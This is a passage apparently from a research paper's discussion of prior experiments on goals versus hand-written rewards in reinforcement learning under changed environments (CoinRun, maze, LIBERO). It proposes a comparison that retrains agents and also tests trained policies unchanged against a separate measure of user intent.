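None of these experiments gave some agents a goal and others a hand-written reward for the same task, then changed the environment in the same way for both. Luo, Cao and Yu compared learned rewards with one another under changed physics, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two interpretations of the same reward. The CoinRun and maze studies kept a goal-like reward and varied the training levels. The LIBERO studies changed the scene or the instruction, but their policies had no reward-based counterpart.

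Such a comparison would need to retrain agents in the new environment to test the specifications, and also run the already trained policies there unchanged to test what they had learned. Both tests would need a separate measure of what the user wanted, since each objective would otherwise be judged by its own standard. The goals and rewards that people wrote in Rani and colleagues' user study would suit this comparison, but that study scored them only in the environments shown in the videos.
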